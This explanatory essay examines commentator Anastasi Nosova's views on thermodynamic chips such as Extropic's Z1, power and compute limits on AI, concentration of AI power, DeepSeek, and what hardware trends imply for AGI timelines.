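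Language models are a harder and more important test. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* gave a preliminary estimate of over 100 times the energy efficiency of an H100 on models resembling transformers, the design behind today's language models. Extropic trained its own models for this instead of moving existing ones to the new chip. It used low-precision weights and only four inputs for each output, to suit the limited wiring between p-bits.

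The method also weakens an argument that Nosova shares with Extropic. She calls AI "just controlled randomness", and Extropic's founder, Guillaume Verdon, makes a similar case in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*. But nearly every step inside a transformer needs a definite number, so Extropic has to average many random samples, which removes the randomness it produced. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so each extra binary digit of precision requires four times as many samples.

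Nosova lists finding the best route, scientific simulation and detecting anomalies among the tasks that suit these chips, and she rules out banking, control systems and medicine because they need certainty. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) likewise recommends such chips for diffusion models and for drawing samples. She also lists "generative AI inference", which is too broad because it covers every language model.

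### Z1 and the test for replacing GPUs

Nosova said in the episode that Extropic's first commercial chip, Z1, was "coming this year" with around 250,000 p-bits. She was right about the size, which Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) gives as 269,568 p-bits on a chip that uses less than one watt. Her timing has proved less accurate. Extropic finished the design and sent it for manufacture by the summer of 2026, but in late November its *Thermodynamic Hardware* still offered only early access in 2027.

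Nosova worries that neighboring elements could disturb one another because a mesh of resistors connects the p-bits. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated hundreds of copies of the random-bit circuit with realistic manufacturing flaws and found that it worked reliably. That result is reassuring about individual p-bits, but it doesn't settle her worry about a quarter of a million of them side by side.

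Larger machines will also need many chips, which brings back the interconnect problem. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) describes a machine that simulates a million p-bits on a network of ordinary reprogrammable digital chips. It matches a single large machine only if the chips exchange values often enough relative to how fast the p-bits update; otherwise, its answers improve more slowly. Extropic plans a cluster of a billion p-bits, which would take about 3,700 Z1 chips. The faster its p-bits update, the faster the links between chips must be.

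Nvidia's CUDA software has had many years to mature. Since the episode, Extropic has released Torx, a free framework for writing programs that use randomness, and described a compiler to translate them for its chips. Programmers now have these tools, but few yet have the hardware or a reason to switch.

If the energy efficiency of GPUs rose by 1.3 times a year, they would need 35 years to close a 10,000-fold gap with Extropic, about 18 years for a 100-fold gap and 9 for a tenfold one. Improving GPUs are therefore a serious threat only if Extropic's advantage on useful work turns out to be closer to tenfold, as it was with the color photographs.

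Thermodynamic chips could ease the limit on advanced chip production capacity, which she doesn't discuss in the episode. Patel expects that limit to hold AI back by 2030. Extropic (2026) says it can use older manufacturing processes, so it wouldn't compete for that capacity. The US Commerce Department has signed a non-binding letter of intent to provide up to $75 million, partly to move production to an American factory.

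Nosova says data center owners won't replace equipment they have spent years optimizing just because a new chip "looks better on paper". She says the chip has to be strikingly better, easier to use and proven. Extropic's Z1 looks better on paper, but to meet her standard, the company would have to run a task that customers already pay for, measure the electricity used by the whole system, and beat the GPUs on sale at the time.

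## What has she said about AGI and the speed of AI progress?

Nosova has made no known forecast of when AGI will arrive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions vary. She never uses the term in the Elektor interview. It also doesn't appear in her podcast's episode descriptions, seventeen newsletter headlines since September 2024, or the titles of the roughly 90 videos that Anastasi In Tech listed in August 2025.

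Her video titles are mild evidence that AGI isn't her subject, since the word would attract plenty of viewers. When Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, appeared on Anastasi In Tech in May 2025, the video's title gave the topic as mind uploading.

She may still have discussed the pace of AI in an episode. Two likely ones are "What comes after LLMs?" (large language models) and "Recent AI Advances Explained. It's All Accelerating!" Both came out before AnastasiInTech's *New Microchip Breakthrough* (10 April 2024). A later video was originally called "New Hype Cycle: Where's the AI Boom Going", but the channel later dropped the first three words. One of these titles suggests excitement and another suggests doubt, but neither is a forecast.

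When she does talk about speed in the interview, she means the growth of the computing that goes into AI, which she puts at four- to fivefold a year. She gives no figure for how quickly the models' abilities improve.

### A sudden advance at one lab

She comes closest to discussing AGI in a conditional remark. Williams asks whether a few labs or hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon and Microsoft) could end up controlling the most powerful systems. "Absolutely, that's already happening," she answers. She adds that if a lab that keeps its models closed makes a "rapid, discontinuous advance", then "a centralization of 'power' is somehow inevitable".

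A discontinuous advance is a jump well beyond the earlier trend. She doesn't say how likely one is, when it might happen or whether it would produce AGI.

She also doesn't explain why power would follow. The usual argument is that a lab with a much better model could use it to develop the next one and earn money for more chips, so its lead would grow. That depends on the lead lasting, but researchers change employers, and rivals can train their own models on the leader's published answers. If rivals caught up within months, "inevitable" would be too strong a word.

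The remark is also hard to reconcile with her description of power, "not algorithms", as the real constraint. A sudden jump at a single lab would more probably come from a better method than from more compute. Chips improve gradually, and rivals can use satellite images to watch a data center being built. A lab could still pull ahead by switching on a much larger site, but Colossus 2 took eight months to quadruple its compute. She therefore seems to accept that algorithms can still matter a great deal.

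She worries more about the labs than about the hyperscalers "who provide the infrastructure". This is reasonable because a cloud company rents computers to many customers, while a lab decides how its model behaves and who may use it.

But labs depend on whoever owns the machines. According to Reletter, her newsletter covered Amazon's Indiana site around January 2026 and described close to a million AI processors. Anthropic's models run there, but Amazon owns the site. *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has a deal for compute with SpaceX. SpaceX belongs to Elon Musk, who founded the rival lab xAI. Google is both a lab and a hyperscaler, and it designs its own AI chips. Nosova says it shipped $6 billion worth of them internally in 2024.

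She worries less about concentration among chipmakers. Nvidia has a clear lead, partly because so many programmers use its CUDA software, but she sees it "challenged on all fronts" by AMD, its own largest customers and startups such as Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a wafer. She also expects chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package, to help newcomers, because a startup could design one specialized part without paying for a complete processor.

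She proposes open models as a remedy for the concentration of AI, calling them "a very positive and viable way" to widen access. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission, but they still need compute, which Williams had asked about. She says reasoning models need up to ten times as much of it. Open models also give little protection in the case that worries her most, because a sudden advance at a closed lab would leave them behind.

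She wants more investment in Europe's chip development, data centers and AI for the sake of "strategic autonomy", the ability to act without depending on other powers, but she doesn't suggest an amount. Her coverage of Japan indicates that she knows public money may not be enough. According to Castbox, one podcast episode examines the country's $67 billion attempt to rebuild its chip industry, and in the *Deep in Tech Newsletter* of 14 September 2025 she asks, "Can Japan really rise back to the top?"

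She leaves electricity off her list for Europe, which is odd because she expects cheap power to decide the race. She also leaves out ASML, the Dutch company whose chip-printing machines already give Europe some leverage.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 that anyone could download. The company had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost only about $5.6 million in GPU time, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer GPUs than they had assumed, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

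Nosova's video on DeepSeek appeared around February 2025 and had 390,000 views by late August. Its original title ended with "NVIDIA is out?" Her answer in the video is unknown, but she addressed the question more generally in the Elektor interview later that year, saying that "despite optimization efforts, the overall trend is clear" and that the need for compute will keep growing.

Her answer is reasonable, because cheaper AI can increase total computing. If a new method cuts the compute for each answer to a tenth and people then ask for twenty times as many answers, total compute doubles. The rental prices Patel reported in early 2026 suggest that demand did keep up. But this only shows that efficiency hasn't removed the need for chips. A forecast of AGI depends more on how much more capable AI becomes when the same chips run better methods, which this evidence doesn't show.

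### From Tesla's chips to power plants

Early episodes covered processors, chip manufacturing and Dojo, the supercomputer Tesla was building to train its driving software. One of the last Dojo episodes came after Tesla's AI Day on 30 September 2022. The channel then focused on AI itself for a while. Six of seven consecutive videos, starting with one on AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system announced that October, were about AI models or research. The other was about Intel's brain-like chips.

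One of them was "Claude AI Explained. How Constitutional AI Works", apparently from early 2023. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a written set of principles. The title shows that she explained the method, but it doesn't indicate her opinion of it.

She soon returned mostly to hardware. Of the fourteen videos she released between the DeepSeek one and late August 2025, only "AI Has Never Been Able To Do It - Until Now" has a title about what AI can do. She came to data centers partly through her interest in photonics. Her newsletter of 8 April 2025 was titled "The Future of Data Centers" and subtitled "Today is a bright day for photonics". She wrote about Colossus 2 on 26 October, four weeks before the podcast episode, and about Hyperion the following March. By about May 2026 she was writing about data centers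 in orbit, under the heading "Will it ever work?"

Her known statements on what limits AI all date from about the second half of 2025 or later, so there is no earlier statement to show that she changed her mind about whether algorithms or power matter more. In the interview she says she has been talking about power "for a while".

Changes in the industry explain most of her return to hardware. By autumn 2022 she had made a video called "Why everyone is building AI Chips". Her 2026 newsletter on Amazon's Indiana site was subtitled "Why everyone is building ASICs and power plants" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task). The question was much the same, but companies had started building power plants too. Her audience may also have encouraged the return. "AI Has Never Been Able To Do It - Until Now" had 130,000 views after two months, while a video on a silicon-free processor had 430,000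 after four. However, the DeepSeek video did nearly as well as the processor video.

At least five of Nosova's videos between 2022 and 2024 cover AI that designs chips or finds better algorithms. One such system, AlphaTensor, searched for ways to multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four grids, and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor found one that needs 47, for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. Better algorithms let the same chip do the same job with less work, and Nosova's growth figures don't include this kind of gain.

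### Why a hardware limit gives no date

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) measured such gains for Epoch AI in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The uncertainty is wide. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 months (5.3-fold a year) to 14 months (1.8-fold a year).

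At the central rate, a data center with no added chips or power could, after three years, train a model that would have required about 23 times the data center's compute at the start. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

Suppose AGI needs R times the effective compute of today's best models. If chips, spending and methods multiply effective compute by c, s and a each year, it will take ln R ÷ ln(c × s × a) years to get there. The table uses Nosova's 1.3 for c, treating it as the gain in performance per dollar; 1.62 for s, from the 62% rise in spending that Fortune reported for 2026; and Epoch AI's 2.8 for a.

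| What improves | Growth per year | Years to 1,000 times | Years to a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.3 times | 26 | 53 |
| Chips and spending | 2.1 times | 9 | 19 |
| Chips and methods | 3.7 times | 5 | 11 |
| Chips, spending and methods | 6.0 times | 4 | 8 |

With the same slow improvement in chips, the wait could be 4 years or 53. The largest unknown is R, which nobody has measured, and no amount of effective compute may be enough without some new idea.

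The short waits in the table also assume that growth continues. Spending can't rise by 62% a year for long, because ten more years of it would bring the yearly total to around $80 trillion, most of what the world economy now produces in a year. The estimate for methods is also weaker than it looks, because it is based on text prediction, which is only loosely related to doing a scientist's job, and its data end in 2023.

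Nosova could be right about hardware and AGI could still come late, because a shortage of chips or power also slows the improvement in methods. Researchers find better methods partly by training models to try them out. If so, the factors in the formula aren't independent, and a hardware limit would delay AGI by more than the table shows. But better AI researchers, human or artificial, could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each one.

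Forecasts published in April 2025 differed by decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, places superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task) around the end of 2027. Ege Erdil, who worked on the Epoch AI study, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it was still decades away.

Nosova's statements about chips and electricity are compatible with either forecast. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so to dispute it she would have to say how much a shortage of compute slows that research.
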